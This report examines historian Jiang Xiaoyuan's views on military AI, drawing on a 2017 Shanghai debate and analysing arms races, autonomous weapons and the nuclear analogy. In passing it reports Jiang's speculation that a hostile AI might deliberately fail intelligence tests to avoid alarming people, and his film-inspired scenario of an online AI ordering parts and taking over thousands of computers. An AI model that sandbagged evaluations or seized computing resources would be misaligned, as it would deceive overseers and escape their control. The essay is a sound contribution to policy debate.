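# Jiang Xiaoyuan on military AI and autonomous weapons

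## Who Jiang Xiaoyuan is and what the debate is about

Jiang Xiaoyuan (江晓原) is a Chinese historian of science at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who warns that artificial intelligence (AI) could eventually destroy humanity. He counts its military use among the dangers and has likened it to the making of the atomic bomb. Yet he also places AI among the controversial things that, for now, have to be done. The main question about his position is whether he opposes military AI or reluctantly supports it, and the evidence comes from a small number of texts. The fullest is the printed record of a public debate in Shanghai on 8 July 2017.

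### Jiang's work and public role

Jiang studied astrophysics before turning to history, and became known for his work on the astronomy of ancient China. In 2017 he headed his university's institute for the history and culture of science. He also writes for general readers. A book review in the national newspaper Science and Technology Daily (2017) quoted his complaint that general histories of science tend to be heavy, dull or long-winded.

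One of Jiang's campaigns that year was unrelated to AI but shows what kind of critic he is. In his 2017 lecture *江晓原：我们不能再跪拜影响因子了！* (roughly, "We can't go on kneeling to the impact factor!"), he attacked Chinese universities' reverence for the British journal *Nature*. The impact factor is the average number of citations that a journal's recent articles receive, and Chinese institutions use it to rank journals and the people who publish in them. Ten years earlier, according to Jiang, an article in *Nature* could earn its author a bonus of 250,000 to 300,000 yuan at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and some universities. He attributed part of the journal's prestige to marketing. From the 1990s, it courted Chinese scientists with free copies and emailed summaries in Chinese.

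Jiang came to this subject through science fiction. Around 2012 he and a colleague, Mu Yunqiu, were studying the short stories that *Nature* publishes. They also translated a selection, in which about ten stories deal with AI, and most of those end badly. In 2015 Jiang thought that Western science fiction writers and frontier researchers had reached an unwritten arrangement, in which the writers question the research and imagine the bad futures it might bring. A sceptic can fairly answer that stories need disasters and are poor evidence of how likely a disaster is. Jiang seems to use them more as a source of questions that researchers are slow to ask.

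His book 今天让科学做什么 (roughly "What should science do today"), new in 2017, sorts science and technology into four kinds, one of which includes AI. At the July debate he explained the attitude behind the book, saying that people used to think science and technology were perfect and endlessly good, and now need to recognize their dangers too. He accepted being called a technological pessimist, meaning someone who expects the harms of some technologies to come to exceed their benefits.

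### The debate of 8 July 2017

This lecture was the 112th in a public series run by the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Bao. It ended a set of lectures on four "unknown territories": space, the polar regions, the deep sea and the internet. More than 300 people came. Two months earlier, AlphaGo, a program made by Google's DeepMind, had beaten the Chinese Go champion Ke Jie 3–0, and people were still thinking about the defeat.

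Wenhui Bao's *人工智能* (2017), published on 18 July, presents the round table under a headline that set two humanities scholars against two natural scientists. Wenhui Bao (2017) published the main lecture and the audience's questions the next day. The newspaper's staff edited both texts, so Jiang's sentences may be shorter and smoother in print than they were in the hall.

The lecturer, Wei Hui, a professor of computer science at Fudan University, argued that AI was much less clever than it looked. He gave the audience an old school puzzle that asks how many chickens and how many rabbits are in a cage with 10 heads and 30 legs. A computer solves the equations at once, Wei said, but would fail if given the puzzle in words. A program that had just taken the mathematics paper of China's university entrance exam scored only 105 because many of the questions were written in prose. Wei also went through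 the forecasts that AI had failed to meet since the 1950s and pointed out that the human brain runs on 25 watts. Under what Wei called the iceberg rule, only a tenth of intelligence is visible, and programs had so far imitated only that tenth.

The case for calm in 2017 rested partly on machines being unable to solve word problems, and that part no longer holds. An ordinary chatbot now easily solves the chicken-and-rabbit word problem using deep learning, which trains large layered networks on data. Wei doubted that deep learning had much in common with the brain, and expected it to fail as a route to brain-like computing. He may still be right that it has little in common with the brain.

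Late in the lecture, Wei acknowledged four social dangers: unequal access to the technology, unemployment, loss of privacy and loss of control. Wei's examples of the last were drones and driverless vehicles, which might run out of control or be hacked. Wei also brought up nuclear weapons near the start of the lecture by recalling *The Terminator*, in which an AI takes control of the nuclear button and destroys the Earth, and asked whether that judgment day was getting closer.

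Lin Longnian, who studies the brain at East China Normal University, was the most relaxed about the future of AI. Lin said that researchers still knew very little about how the brain works and had barely started studying brain-like machines. Lin nonetheless expected conscious robots to become a major research field in which every country would invest heavily. Wei suggested a legal limit, like the one on cloning, that would let programs imitate calculation, reasoning and memory but not consciousness. Jiang added that an AI with bad intentions might deliberately fail an intelligence test to avoid putting people on their guard.

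Lin also spoke admiringly of the American military. DARPA, the US Defense Department's advanced research agency, had backed early work on the internet and GPS. In 2008 it began funding three laboratories to build a computer modelled on the mammalian brain, and in 2014 one of them, IBM, announced a chip called TrueNorth. Lin cited this as the sort of foresight China needed. The example shows how hard it is to treat military AI as a separate subject, since a military research agency paid for a chip that a brain scientist could praise without mentioning war.

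The fourth speaker, the Fudan sociologist Yu Hai, kept the discussion moving and mostly sided with Jiang. Yu borrowed Marx's idea of alienation, in which something people make turns against them. Yu then gave the best-known summary of Jiang's view in the record, that humanity is playing with the two most dangerous fires, biotechnology and AI. Yu attributed these words to Jiang, who was on the same stage and is not recorded as objecting, but Yu did not say when or where Jiang had used them.

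### What counts as military AI

Jiang's own phrase in the debate was 军事用途的人工智能, "AI for military uses". He did not say which uses, and they differ a great deal.

In this report, military AI means any use of artificial intelligence by armed forces, from sorting intelligence to choosing targets. GZERO Media's *Robots are coming to a battlefield near you* lists image recognition, cyber warfare, strategic planning, logistics, bomb disposal, and command and control. Much of this does not involve firing weapons. The term "autonomous weapon" is much narrower and means a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots".

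People often run together three kinds of system that leave very different decisions to the machine.

The American MQ-9 Reaper is a remotely piloted drone. A crew on the ground flies it by satellite link, watches the video and decides when to fire a missile. People also choose the target, even though the drone looks like a robot because it has no pilot on board.

Israel's Harpy picks its own targets. A crew launches it towards an area, where it circles and searches for enemy radar signals. When it detects one that matches its instructions, it dives into the source and explodes, without anyone approving that particular target. The Harpy dates from around 1990 and doesn't use modern machine learning, so a weapon can be autonomous without sophisticated AI.

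The Gospel, software that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, analyzes intelligence data and recommends targets to strike. It is military AI but not an autonomous weapon, because an analyst or officer accepts or rejects each recommendation. However, an officer who has a long list and little time may approve most of it with hardly a look.

The third term, human control, is the requirement that a person make the decision to use force or be able to stop it. States disagree on how much control is needed. The Reaper's crew controls every shot. Sailors who supervise an automatic gun against incoming missiles have less control, since the gun fires by itself and they can only switch it off. The last human decision with the Harpy is to launch it.

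A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez described a possible tipping point at which combat becomes too fast for people to respond, so armies have to leave them out altogether. The guest asked how anyone would then control escalation or end a war fought at superhuman speed, and had no good answer. The scenario is hypothetical, but it explains why a promise to keep a person involved may be hard to honour once an enemy has stopped doing so.

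Governments use the same vocabulary. On 11 March 2026 a spokesman for China's defence ministry, Senior Colonel Jiang Bin, answered a question about American use of AI tools in operations against Venezuela and Iran. He warned against letting algorithms hold the power of life and death, and Tencent News reported his answer under a headline calling for people to stay in charge, *人工智能军事应用应坚持由人主导、防止失控*. The spokesman has no connection with the historian Jiang Xiaoyuan. Their surnames, 蒋 and 江 respectively, are different characters that sound alike to a foreign ear.

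### What Jiang has said about AI, and when

Jiang's dated statements on AI fall within about two years.

- 2015: Speaking about *Lucy*, a film in which a woman's mental powers grow without limit, Jiang said that the step from today's narrow AI to AI of human level might take decades, but that the next step, to AI far above human level, would be very quick. If people lost control, they would begin to lose it at the human level, and beyond that they would lose it completely.
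- Before July 2017, exact date unknown: Jiang spoke of the "two fires", as Yu reported, and by his own account compared the development of AI to raising a tiger that will one day be big enough to eat its keeper.
- 8 July 2017, at the round table: Jiang said that mass unemployment would make society unstable beyond repair and that AI might finally destroy humanity. He wanted some technologies stopped at the source, which means preventing their development instead of regulating them afterwards. On military AI he said that the Americans were keenest on it, that it resembled the work on the atomic bomb, and that if China developed it, China should do so in the spirit of "two bombs, one satellite", its Cold War programme to build nuclear weapons, missiles and a satellite.
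- 8 July 2017, on factory robots: China led the world in using them, Jiang said, but local governments should not encourage factories to install them merely to cut costs.
- 8 July 2017, in reply to the audience: A personnel manager described a solar-panel workshop in Hangzhou that had shrunk from more than 300 workers to 80. Jiang answered that people without work might spend their unlimited time storing up discontent. To another questioner, who hoped that humans and machines could evolve together, he replied that merging the two might only be a gentle way of wiping humans out, because whoever can implant memories can control thought.

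This list covers jobs more than war. In the printed debate, Jiang devotes one sentence specifically to military AI, and most of the surrounding text is about the atomic bomb. He names no specific AI weapon or battle, and does not distinguish between a machine that sorts photographs and one that kills. His general arguments about technologies that become more dangerous as they become more powerful do apply to weapons, but he leaves readers to make that connection.

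The record from 2018 to 2026 is almost empty. It contains no dated statement by Jiang on ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, on drones in Ukraine or on targeting software in Gaza, though he may well have written about all of them. In July 2017, when AI was in the news for playing Go, he called military AI something that has to be done, but that does not show whether he would still say so.

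## Why Jiang treats military use as a present danger

Jiang's case for urgency about military AI has to be inferred from remarks he made mostly about other things. He has called AI dangerous and said that the Americans want military AI now. But he did not say in what order AI's dangers would arrive, either in his 2015 interview or at the 2017 round table.

The interview helps support Yu's attribution of the "two fires" to Jiang. In April 2015 Jiang told Wenhui Bao that AI and bioengineering were the two most dangerous things people were doing, so the view was in print two years before the debate. In the same article the reporter, Liu Liyuan, not Jiang, sets out three levels of worry about AI: misuse and technical faults, then people leaving every decision to computers, and finally machines that turn on people. The list is ordered by severity, gives no dates and does not mention weapons.

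Jiang came closest to setting out a sequence of dangers at the round table, where he described a chain from mass unemployment to the possible destruction of humanity. That chain does not include war, so the claim that he treats military use as a present danger is an inference that requires four premises.

1. Armed forces already want the technology. Jiang said this about the Americans in July 2017.
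2. A weapon can do harm without being conscious or cleverer than people. Jiang did not say this. It is a reconstruction, and the argument needs it because so many of his other warnings concern superior machines.
3. The harmful edge of the "double-edged sword" grows faster than the useful one. Jiang said roughly this, about AI in general.
4. Waiting is riskier than acting early. This is the point of Jiang's comparison with raising a tiger, which he made while discussing driverless cars.

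The conclusion that military AI is dangerous already, and not only at some later stage, is also a reconstruction.

### Armed forces already want the technology

Jiang's remark about the Americans was hardly controversial in 2017. The day before the debate, Sun Zhenan of the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation described AI's opportunities to the People's Daily, saying it could make high-level predictions and decisions in finance, medicine, business and military command. Zhu Yehua (2017) quoted Sun in *人工智能是否会威胁人类，现两极观点* (roughly "Will AI threaten humanity? Two poles of opinion"), a survey of that summer's arguments in which nobody singled out weapons. Among those who were worried, the investor Kai-Fu Lee feared economic imbalance and a shift in global power, and Elon Musk called AI the greatest threat facing civilization.

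The military's appetite for AI became easier to see in March 2018, when Google's staff learned that the company was working on Project Maven, an American military programme that used AI to analyze drone footage. More than 4,000 of them signed a letter against it, and Google decided to pull out after 2019. Wang Yanyu, a historian of science and technology at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, described the episode in *人工智能风险研究* ("Research on AI risk", 2020) and put the number of American military AI projects at about 592. Wang doubted that Google's restraint would last, and noted that Amazon was promoting its image recognition to the Pentagon.

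By 2026 the argument could rest on systems already in use rather than on plans and contracts. Okaiyeto, Zhang and colleagues write in *Toward a global convention on AI warfare* that armed forces have already deployed AI-assisted targeting, reconnaissance and autonomous systems in conflicts such as those in Ukraine and the Middle East. Robin Geiss, the director of the UN's disarmament research institute, said "Machine warfare is coming" in a lecture at Tsinghua University that Carol Yang reported for the South China Morning Post.

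The reported American use of AI against Venezuela and Iran fits this pattern. In a question to the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman, as printed by Tencent News, a journalist cited reports of extensive use in both operations but did not name a program or say what the tools did. They could have sorted intercepted messages or picked targets. The reports therefore support the broad claim about military AI but do not show whether any autonomous weapon took part.

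In a dispute with the US government, Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, insisted on keeping its technology out of fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, according to Jiang Tianjiao (2026) in *Anthropic and the Risks of Military Applications of Artificial Intelligence*. The government then told the relevant agencies to phase out Anthropic's products. (Jiang Tianjiao, a researcher at Fudan University, is not related to Jiang Xiaoyuan.) TRT World's *China warns US military use of AI could breach ethical limits* (2026) describes a wider demand behind the dispute that American technology companies give the military unrestricted access to their AI.

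A supplier set two limits, and its customer preferred losing the supplier to accepting them. This is good evidence that the customer wanted unrestricted access. It is weaker evidence about weapons in the field, because a government may want such access on principle, so that no company decides what an army may do, without planning to let a chatbot fire weapons.

Jiang also stated the premise too narrowly. He said that military AI was what the Americans were now most enthusiastic about, and did not say whether other countries wanted it too. Kristin Huang reports in *Xiangshan Forum in Beijing asks whether military AI will make war more acceptable*, for the South China Morning Post, that China, Russia and the United States are all competing to use AI across their armed forces. This wider competition strengthens the premise, but it is awkward for a Chinese speaker who wants to present the technology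 as an American enthusiasm.

### A weapon does not have to be clever

Most of Jiang's own warnings are about machines that surpass their makers. In 2015 he rejected the idea that a creation cannot surpass its creator, arguing that no theorem proves it and that children are often cleverer than their parents. He also described a board-game program on his computer that kept improving by studying experts' games online, until he was winning less than a fifth of the time. Then he found a line of play from the Ming dynasty that the online databases lacked, and his winning rate rose to 70%. He said he would be frightened by a program that made up its own rule to learn from an opponent who kept beating it. He admitted that evidence for anything of the kind was hard to find.

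A weapon can kill the wrong people without any of this. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashed after an automatic system misinterpreted a sensor's data and overrode the pilots. Wang lists the crash among cases of AI out of control. That stretches the word "AI" a good deal, but the example is useful because the software was so simple, yet it controlled something dangerous and the people on board could not take back control in time.

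Jiang Tianjiao makes the same sort of objection to arming language models. In *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang Ran, 2026), a China Daily interview, the Fudan researcher says that current models are too unpredictable, unstable and unsafe for lethal autonomous weapons, and that an error on the battlefield could have grave humanitarian consequences. This danger comes from the models' shortcomings, so a better model might reduce it, whereas Jiang Xiaoyuan's fear of superior machines grows as models improve.

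Wang distinguishes these problems more carefully than Jiang does. Wang lists military risks among those AI already poses, along with fraud and cyberattacks. Wang considers an AI that wakes up and decides to rule people a philosophical idea with no real prospect of being built, and worries more about systems that can change their own goals. Wang mentions a South Korean gun turret that can in principle operate without human intervention as one of the steps that might lead to such systems. Wang also cites the Chinese scholar Liu Yidong, who argued that AI could threaten people's safety well before it surpassed them in every respect, for example by producing knowledge that lets someone cause mass destruction.

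Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues made the case most directly in a 2024 paper, *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They call autonomous weapons a nearer problem than superintelligence because the danger depends on fewer assumptions about how technology will develop. When machines replace soldiers, an attacking country loses fewer lives and its government faces less opposition at home, so governments may start more wars. This argument holds even if the weapons are not highly intelligent and do exactly what their commanders want.

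Their argument for urgency is more disciplined than Jiang's because they base it on the incentives of governments rather than on his general distrust of powerful technology. They also explain why a technology that stays fully under control could still make the world more violent, which Jiang does not.

The philosopher Xu Yingjin, who teaches at Fudan, raises an objection that seems to apply directly to Jiang. In *阐释的偏差* (roughly "Biases of interpretation"), Xu argues that science-fiction films misrepresent AI by giving it a human-shaped body that it often lacks and abilities that it does not have, which leaves the public with needless hopes or panic. Xu grants that the films have also made AI famous and indirectly won it commercial and official support.

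In a 2015 interview, Jiang used the film *Eagle Eye* and the television series *Person of Interest* to explain how an AI could do harm without a robot body. He said an AI on the internet could order parts, have a product assembled and take control of thousands of computers. He may be right, but a screenwriter's plot does not make this any more probable. The same applies to his idea that rebellious machines would fail intelligence tests on purpose, which he had already put forward in that interview.

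Xu's point hardly applies to weapons, though. The Harpy, for example, owes nothing to cinema. If anything, films lead people to underestimate the danger of military AI, because someone who expects a metal skeleton with red eyes may not notice a list of recommended targets on an officer's screen. Officials add to the confusion. TRT World reported that the Chinese defence ministry's spokesman used *The Terminator* to illustrate a warning about military algorithms.

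Tech Policy Press' *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI* argues that fear of nuclear catastrophe helped to win public support for arms control, and that similar concern about autonomous weapons could do the same. But people who feared nuclear war were afraid of a bomb that existed and could do what they feared. Fear of a robot uprising might lead to a law that bans conscious machines but doesn't restrict drones.

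### The harmful edge of the sword

Jiang made his remark about the two edges in an exchange with Yu and Lin. Yu had said that an AI that ended in human extinction would violate the highest principle, existence. Lin answered that extinction was not certain, because there was a 50% chance that people would wipe out the machines and a 50% chance that the machines would wipe out people. Jiang asked why people should develop the machines at all if those were the odds. He added that the two edges of the sword were becoming less and less equal, and that the harmful side kept growing.

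Jiang offered no measurement to support this claim. Read charitably, it means that a more powerful technology raises the worst possible loss faster than it raises the likely gain. Liu Yidong, again as Wang reports, comes close to giving a reason. Liu argues that some harms of a double-edged technology cannot be offset or repaired, whatever benefits come with them. A cure for one disease, for example, does not cancel out a massacre. Liu adds that terrible mistakes keep getting easier to make, so that even people with little power can now make one.

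Wang quotes the Dutch peace organization PAX, which warned that autonomous weapons could be mass-produced cheaply because, unlike nuclear weapons, they do not need rare materials. In August 2018 a drone carrying explosives flew towards Venezuela's president at a military ceremony and blew up. Wang treats this as an early case of terrorists using military technology, although the attack would have required only a remotely guided drone, not an autonomous one.

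The metaphor of a double-edged sword works less well for military AI than for AI in general, because a weapon's benefit is often what causes its harm. According to Huang, a retired Chinese major general told the Xiangshan Forum, a security conference in Beijing, that robots would spare soldiers' lives and make war easier. Sparing soldiers is the benefit, and it does harm by making war easier. One can still argue that the harm is smaller than the benefit. Software that recognizes a school or an ambulance, for example, might stop a strike that a tired crew would have carried out. Jiang did not discuss that possibility, and without some comparison of lives saved and lost, his claim about the two edges remains a judgment.

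Lin raised a different objection to the metaphor, saying that the harm comes from people who use science, not from scientists. Lin argued that fearing science would not help a nation survive or stop humanity from developing. When Wenhui Bao's reporter Li Siwen asked why the good should outweigh the bad, Lin replied that people had invented weapons of mass destruction and were still here. Lin added that environmental changes had caused past extinctions and that no species had caused its own.

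The argument from survival proves little, since only survivors can make it, and a war can be catastrophic without killing everybody. The distinction between scientists and users is more defensible. Someone who studies how the visual cortex finds the edge of a leopard has not bombed anyone, even if a targeting program later uses the method. But autonomous weapons weaken this distinction. An engineer who decides what counts as a target makes part of the decision that a soldier used to make, possibly years before the attack, and leaves the user with fewer choices.

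Some researchers have rejected Lin's excuse. Joseph Redmon, who created YOLO, a widely used system for spotting objects in images, left computer vision research because of its military uses and its threat to privacy. Kevin Zakka, a former robotics researcher at Google Brain, replied that scientists should not stop work over its possible bad effects, and should use their influence to warn people. Wang thinks most researchers will side with Zakka. That seems right, and it supports Jiang's position more than Lin's, because if individual conscience rarely stops a line of research, anyone who wants it stopped needs another way to do so.

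### The tiger while it is small

Jiang's best-known comparison came from an exchange with Wei about driverless cars. Wei had shown a slide with the claim that when a driverless car causes an accident, there may be nobody to convict. Jiang asked what Wei could do about such dangers. Wei answered that researchers' understanding of them was still shallow, so they would keep advancing the technology.

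"Don't you think there's a problem?" Jiang asked. Wei agreed and gave an example. A car's camera can mistake other red and green things for traffic lights, so an engineer might give every junction an internet address and let the car look up the state of the lights online. The idea sounds perfect, but someone could hack the site and change the signals. Wei said a designer who has thought of a new method will want to try it anyway.

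Jiang returned to his tiger comparison, which comes from the proverb 养虎为患, and said that people always comforted themselves by thinking the tiger was small and far from eating anyone. He asked whether it would not be more reasonable to think about the dangers first and then decide whether to raise it. Wei replied that as long as risks were small or could still be controlled, researchers thought mainly about whether something was difficult and whether it could be done.

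Jiang's comparison depends on the assumptions that the tiger is sure to grow and that nobody will be able to cage it later. He had defended something like the second assumption in 2015, when he said that people might not recognize a dangerous change in AI at once, and that it could be too late by the time the signs were clear.

For weapons, the first assumption looks sound, given how many armies are now developing military AI. The second is less secure, because governments can sometimes give up weapons they have already built. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which Tech Policy Press cites as a success, prohibits the development and possession of a kind of weapon that states already had. Software would be harder to give up, because it is easy to copy and the same program may have peaceful uses.

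Wei's reply also makes a reasonable point. Engineers often learn what can go wrong only by building something, and a ban on every technology with an imaginable danger would have stopped many useful ones. Jiang's rule needs a way to tell early on which technologies will become dangerous, and he did not provide one at the debate.

But "small or still controllable" is now a poor description of military AI. Armies use AI to choose targets in wars, so the risks are no longer small. Whether people can still control them varies by system, and Wei had already named drones in the lecture among the technologies that might run out of control. The legal limit Wei favoured would not help much either, because it would stop researchers from giving machines consciousness, which a Harpy does not have.

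## What Jiang would do while rivals build

Two of Jiang's remarks in the July 2017 debate are in tension. He said that some technologies must be stopped at the source. After a single reply from the brain scientist Lin Longnian, he counted AI among the things people now have no choice but to do. Wenhui Bao tried to combine both positions in the headline of its round-table record, roughly "AI: sprint for originality while putting on the ethical brakes".

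### Controversial, but unavoidable for now

The second remark rests on the classification in his book 今天让科学做什么. Jiang described two of its four types to the audience: controversial things that there is no need to do, and controversial things that now have to be done, such as AI. The other two types may cover uncontroversial things, divided the same way, but this is a guess based on the two he described.

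The classification makes the contradiction smaller. "Some technologies" need not include AI, and Jiang could have wanted to stop only controversial technologies that nobody needs, though he gave no example of one. But he made the remark just after asking why anyone should develop machines that had an even chance of wiping people out, so he clearly had some kind of AI in mind. Later, after calling AI unavoidable, he still asked whether to raise the tiger at all, which makes little sense if nobody has a choice.

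Jiang probably held both views, thinking that AI was a bad thing to develop and that China could not risk leaving it to others. Lin probably hadn't changed his mind, since Jiang had already written the book. Jiang's use of "now" (现在) suggests that a technology could stop being unavoidable if rivals gave it up, though he did not say how anyone would recognize that moment.

His demand for stopping at the source also goes against researchers' strong habit of thinking that innovation has no forbidden zones. Wang Yanyu lists this idea among the reasons present methods of governing AI's risks fail. Jiang was asking for a forbidden zone but did not say who would enforce it.

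### Lin's warning and Einstein's letter

Lin replied that if China did not develop AI, American and British scientists would still press ahead. A country that stopped developing its science and technology, Lin argued, could only be wiped out or end up like the China of a hundred years earlier, which fell behind and was beaten (落后挨打). The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes how science and technology helped to rescue China from foreign aggression and internal collapse, and argues that this history still shapes how the Chinese state and society deal with AI.

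But Lin starts with a country that gives up AI and ends with one whose science has stopped altogether, which nobody on the stage had proposed. A country could refuse to build weapons that choose their own targets and still continue with machine translation and brain research.

Lin then said that by Jiang's standard brain research was evil too, because it kills animals, even though the knowledge could save patients with brain diseases. Jiang conceded the point about rivals, saying "if we don't do it, others will". He then gave the example of Einstein. In Jiang's telling, Einstein pushed for the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the atomic bomb, by writing to President Roosevelt that Nazi Germany was researching such a bomb and would threaten the free world. Late in life Einstein signed a declaration demanding a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. Jiang concluded that Einstein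 had come to see the bomb as something evil in itself that he had helped bring about because he had no choice.

The letter of 2 August 1939, which the physicist Leo Szilard largely drafted, is more cautious than that. Einstein told Roosevelt that a chain reaction in uranium might soon be possible and that very powerful bombs might follow, though this was less certain. He asked for regular contact between the government and the physicists, a supply of uranium ore and faster research. He gave only hints about Germany, noting that it had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had taken over and that scientists in Berlin were repeating American work. He did not mention a free world. Roosevelt responded by setting up a small committee. The Manhattan Project began only in 1942, and Einstein never worked on it.

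The declaration is almost certainly the Russell–Einstein Manifesto, which Einstein signed in April 1955, days before he died, and which the philosopher Bertrand Russell made public that July. Besides a ban on using the bomb, its eleven signatories wanted governments to admit publicly that a world war could not serve their purposes, and to settle all their disputes peacefully. They thought an agreement to give up nuclear weapons would reduce tension and the fear of sudden attack, but they did not expect it to survive the outbreak of war. They expected both sides to then start making hydrogen bombs, because if only one side made them, that side would win. Jiang brought up the manifesto in reply to Lin, whose argument is very close to this one.

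Jiang also left out an awkward part of Einstein's story. Germany never came close to building a bomb, and Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing had he known that the Germans would fail. Joseph Rotblat, who also signed the manifesto, had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos and left around the end of 1944, when he learned that Germany had no bomb programme to fear. Most of his colleagues stayed, and the following August the United States dropped the bomb on Japan. The project had seemed necessary because of a mistaken belief about a rival, and it continued after the mistake was discovered. Jiang's own claim about a rival was sounder, since the Americans really were developing military AI. But anyone who builds a weapon because it is unavoidable "now" needs a way to notice when that is no longer true, and few of the people involved in 1945 had one.

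### The spirit of "two bombs, one satellite"

Jiang gave military AI as an example of why AI has to be developed. He added that if China followed the Americans in developing military AI, it should do so in the frame of mind (心态) in which it had pursued "two bombs, one satellite". He put this conditionally and did not say outright that China should build military AI, although he had just given a reason why it would have to.

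He did not describe the frame of mind either. In China the phrase usually stands for self-reliance. The Soviet Union withdrew its advisers in 1960, but China still tested an atomic bomb in October 1964 and launched a satellite in April 1970. In *战略必争领域的“非对称”赶超*, Jiao Zhengshan and Sun Lie (2025) review the disputes over this history and present the programme as a case of "asymmetric" catching up in a field where China could not risk losing. A weaker country catches up this way by concentrating on a few decisive capabilities instead of trying to match its rival everywhere. A country that applied this approach to military AI would build it eagerly.

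Jiang probably meant something gloomier, since he had just called the bomb evil and said that its makers had no choice. On the day of the 1964 test, the Chinese government promised never to use nuclear weapons first and proposed a world summit on banning them. If Jiang had this in mind, his advice was to build the weapon and campaign against it at the same time. That reading fits both parts of his position, but nothing in the debate confirms it.

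### Why both sides build

A small example shows how strong Lin's argument is and where it can fail. The example and its numbers were invented for this report, and neither Lin nor Jiang used anything like it. Two states each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back. Each cell gives the payoff to state A, then to state B.

| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
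| **A builds** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by building and 3 by holding back. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so both build and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. This can happen even if neither is aggressive or stupid. Jiang Tianjiao, the Fudan researcher whom Yang interviewed in March 2026, warned of a real version, in which the American drive to integrate AI deeply into the armed forces sets off a global arms race.

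An agreement can change the payoffs if someone checks compliance. Suppose that inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and that being caught reduces the cheat's payoff by *c*. Building against a restrained rival then yields 4 − *pc* on average. Restraint yields 3, so it is better when *pc* > 1. Inspectors have to catch more than half of all violations if the penalty is 2, and more than a quarter if it is 4. If the penalty is 1 or less, even perfect inspection does not make restraint the better choice.

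Trust still matters after that, because a state that expects its rival to cheat will cheat too if nobody punishes it when both have built. Let *q* be the chance that the rival keeps its word. Restraint yields 3*q* on average and building yields *q*(4 − *pc*) + (1 − *q*), so restraint is better only when *q* > 1/*pc*. With a penalty of 2 (*c*) and inspectors who catch 80% of violations (*p*), each state must think the other more than 62.5% likely to comply.

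The difficult number for autonomous weapons is *p*, because software is much harder to find and much easier to change overnight than a missile silo. A drone with a camera, a radio link and software that recognizes trucks could draw a box around a truck and wait for an operator to approve the attack, or it could attack without waiting. The airframe, explosive and chip are the same in both versions, so an inspector who counts drones can't tell which version a country would use. The inspector would have to read the code, and an army could replace the code after the inspection. Armies also have a respectable reason to keep such code secret, because an enemy who has read it may learn how to fool it.

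Some violations could be detected, because large programmes need contracts, exercises and many employees, and some employees talk, as Google's did about Project Maven. But detecting more than half of all violations would be hard, because a violation may be a software update.

The payoffs are also open to challenge, which creates a problem for Jiang's position. The payoff of 4 assumes that a state which builds alone comes out ahead. If the technology is likely to escape its owner's control, as Jiang feared of AI in general, building alone may be worth less than 3, and a state should hold back whenever its rival does. If building alone is worth less than nothing, a state should hold back even when its rival builds. Agreeing with Lin therefore means treating military AI as much less dangerous to its owner than Jiang's tiger. Jiang could plausibly reply that the weapons are useful now and the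 loss of control comes later, but the tiger's keeper reasons the same way.

### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Jiang's comparison of military AI to nuclear weapons has critics at his own university. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (roughly "Getting past the nuclear analogy trap"), argue that the comparison misleads people who want to govern AI. They criticize, among others, Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison, who looked to nuclear arms control for ways to prevent an AI arms race, and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, who in July 2023 called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency for AI.

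Su and Jia accept that nuclear technology and AI each stand out from the other technologies of their time, but the two differ. Nuclear technology came out of secret laboratories and has a limited range of uses, while AI spreads through open research and has uses that nobody can list in advance. Nuclear regulators know what the danger is and mainly lack information about where it is, whereas, according to Su and Jia, nobody knows what the dangers of AI will be. Nuclear controls also work on scarce materials, such as uranium and plutonium, and on large plants, but AI depends on algorithms, data and computing power. Su and Jia doubt that export controls can contain these, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek, which publishes its models openly. They dismiss controls on computing power a little too quickly, since advanced chips are physical objects that governments can count. Controls on chips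 may slow the training of the largest models, but they would have little effect on a small program that recognizes trucks.

They also object to treating China and the United States as a new pair of Cold War superpowers. The two economies depend on each other, and other countries matter more than they did then. Proposing nuclear-style controls may even speed up a race. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricted countries that had not yet tested a bomb, so governments that remember it have a reason to hurry before anyone writes the rules for AI.

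Jiang used the bomb to explain why a country might build something it thinks evil, and that comparison holds despite the technical differences. He was not proposing an inspectorate, so much of this criticism does not apply to him. The Cold War objection does, because he named only the Americans and recalled "two bombs, one satellite", which suggested a race between two countries with a finish line. The nuclear race had something like one, since a country that could retaliate already had most of the security it wanted, but nobody knows how much military AI would be enough.

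A second Chinese study gives a reason to doubt that military AI is unavoidable in the way the bomb was. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义*, describe AI as an improvement to existing forces. It makes individual units more capable and unmanned ones cheaper, lets them fight in looser networks that survive damage better, and speeds up the cycle of observing, deciding and acting. They conclude that it strengthens the conventional deterrence of great powers but does not change the stability that rests on nuclear weapons. If they are right, Lin's talk of a country being wiped out is exaggerated, because China had no bomb in 1955 but now has a nuclear arsenal that would deter even an attacker with better software.

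That conclusion is disputed. Su and Jia report a widespread worry that AI could make nuclear retaliation less credible. AI might, for instance, help an attacker find hidden missiles and submarines, which would make falling behind far more dangerous.

### Wei's limit at consciousness

Wei, the computer scientist, made the debate's only concrete legal proposal, a limit at machine consciousness. Yu Hai, the sociologist, had mentioned the ethical limits on cloning, and Wei thought cloning law was a good model. He supported the limit with two films. In *I, Robot*, a company wants to destroy the one robot that has become self-aware and dreams. In *A.I.*, an artificial boy outlives the parents he loves and finally sinks himself in the sea. The films were odd evidence for Wei to use, because he had just argued that real AI was far cruder than people imagined.

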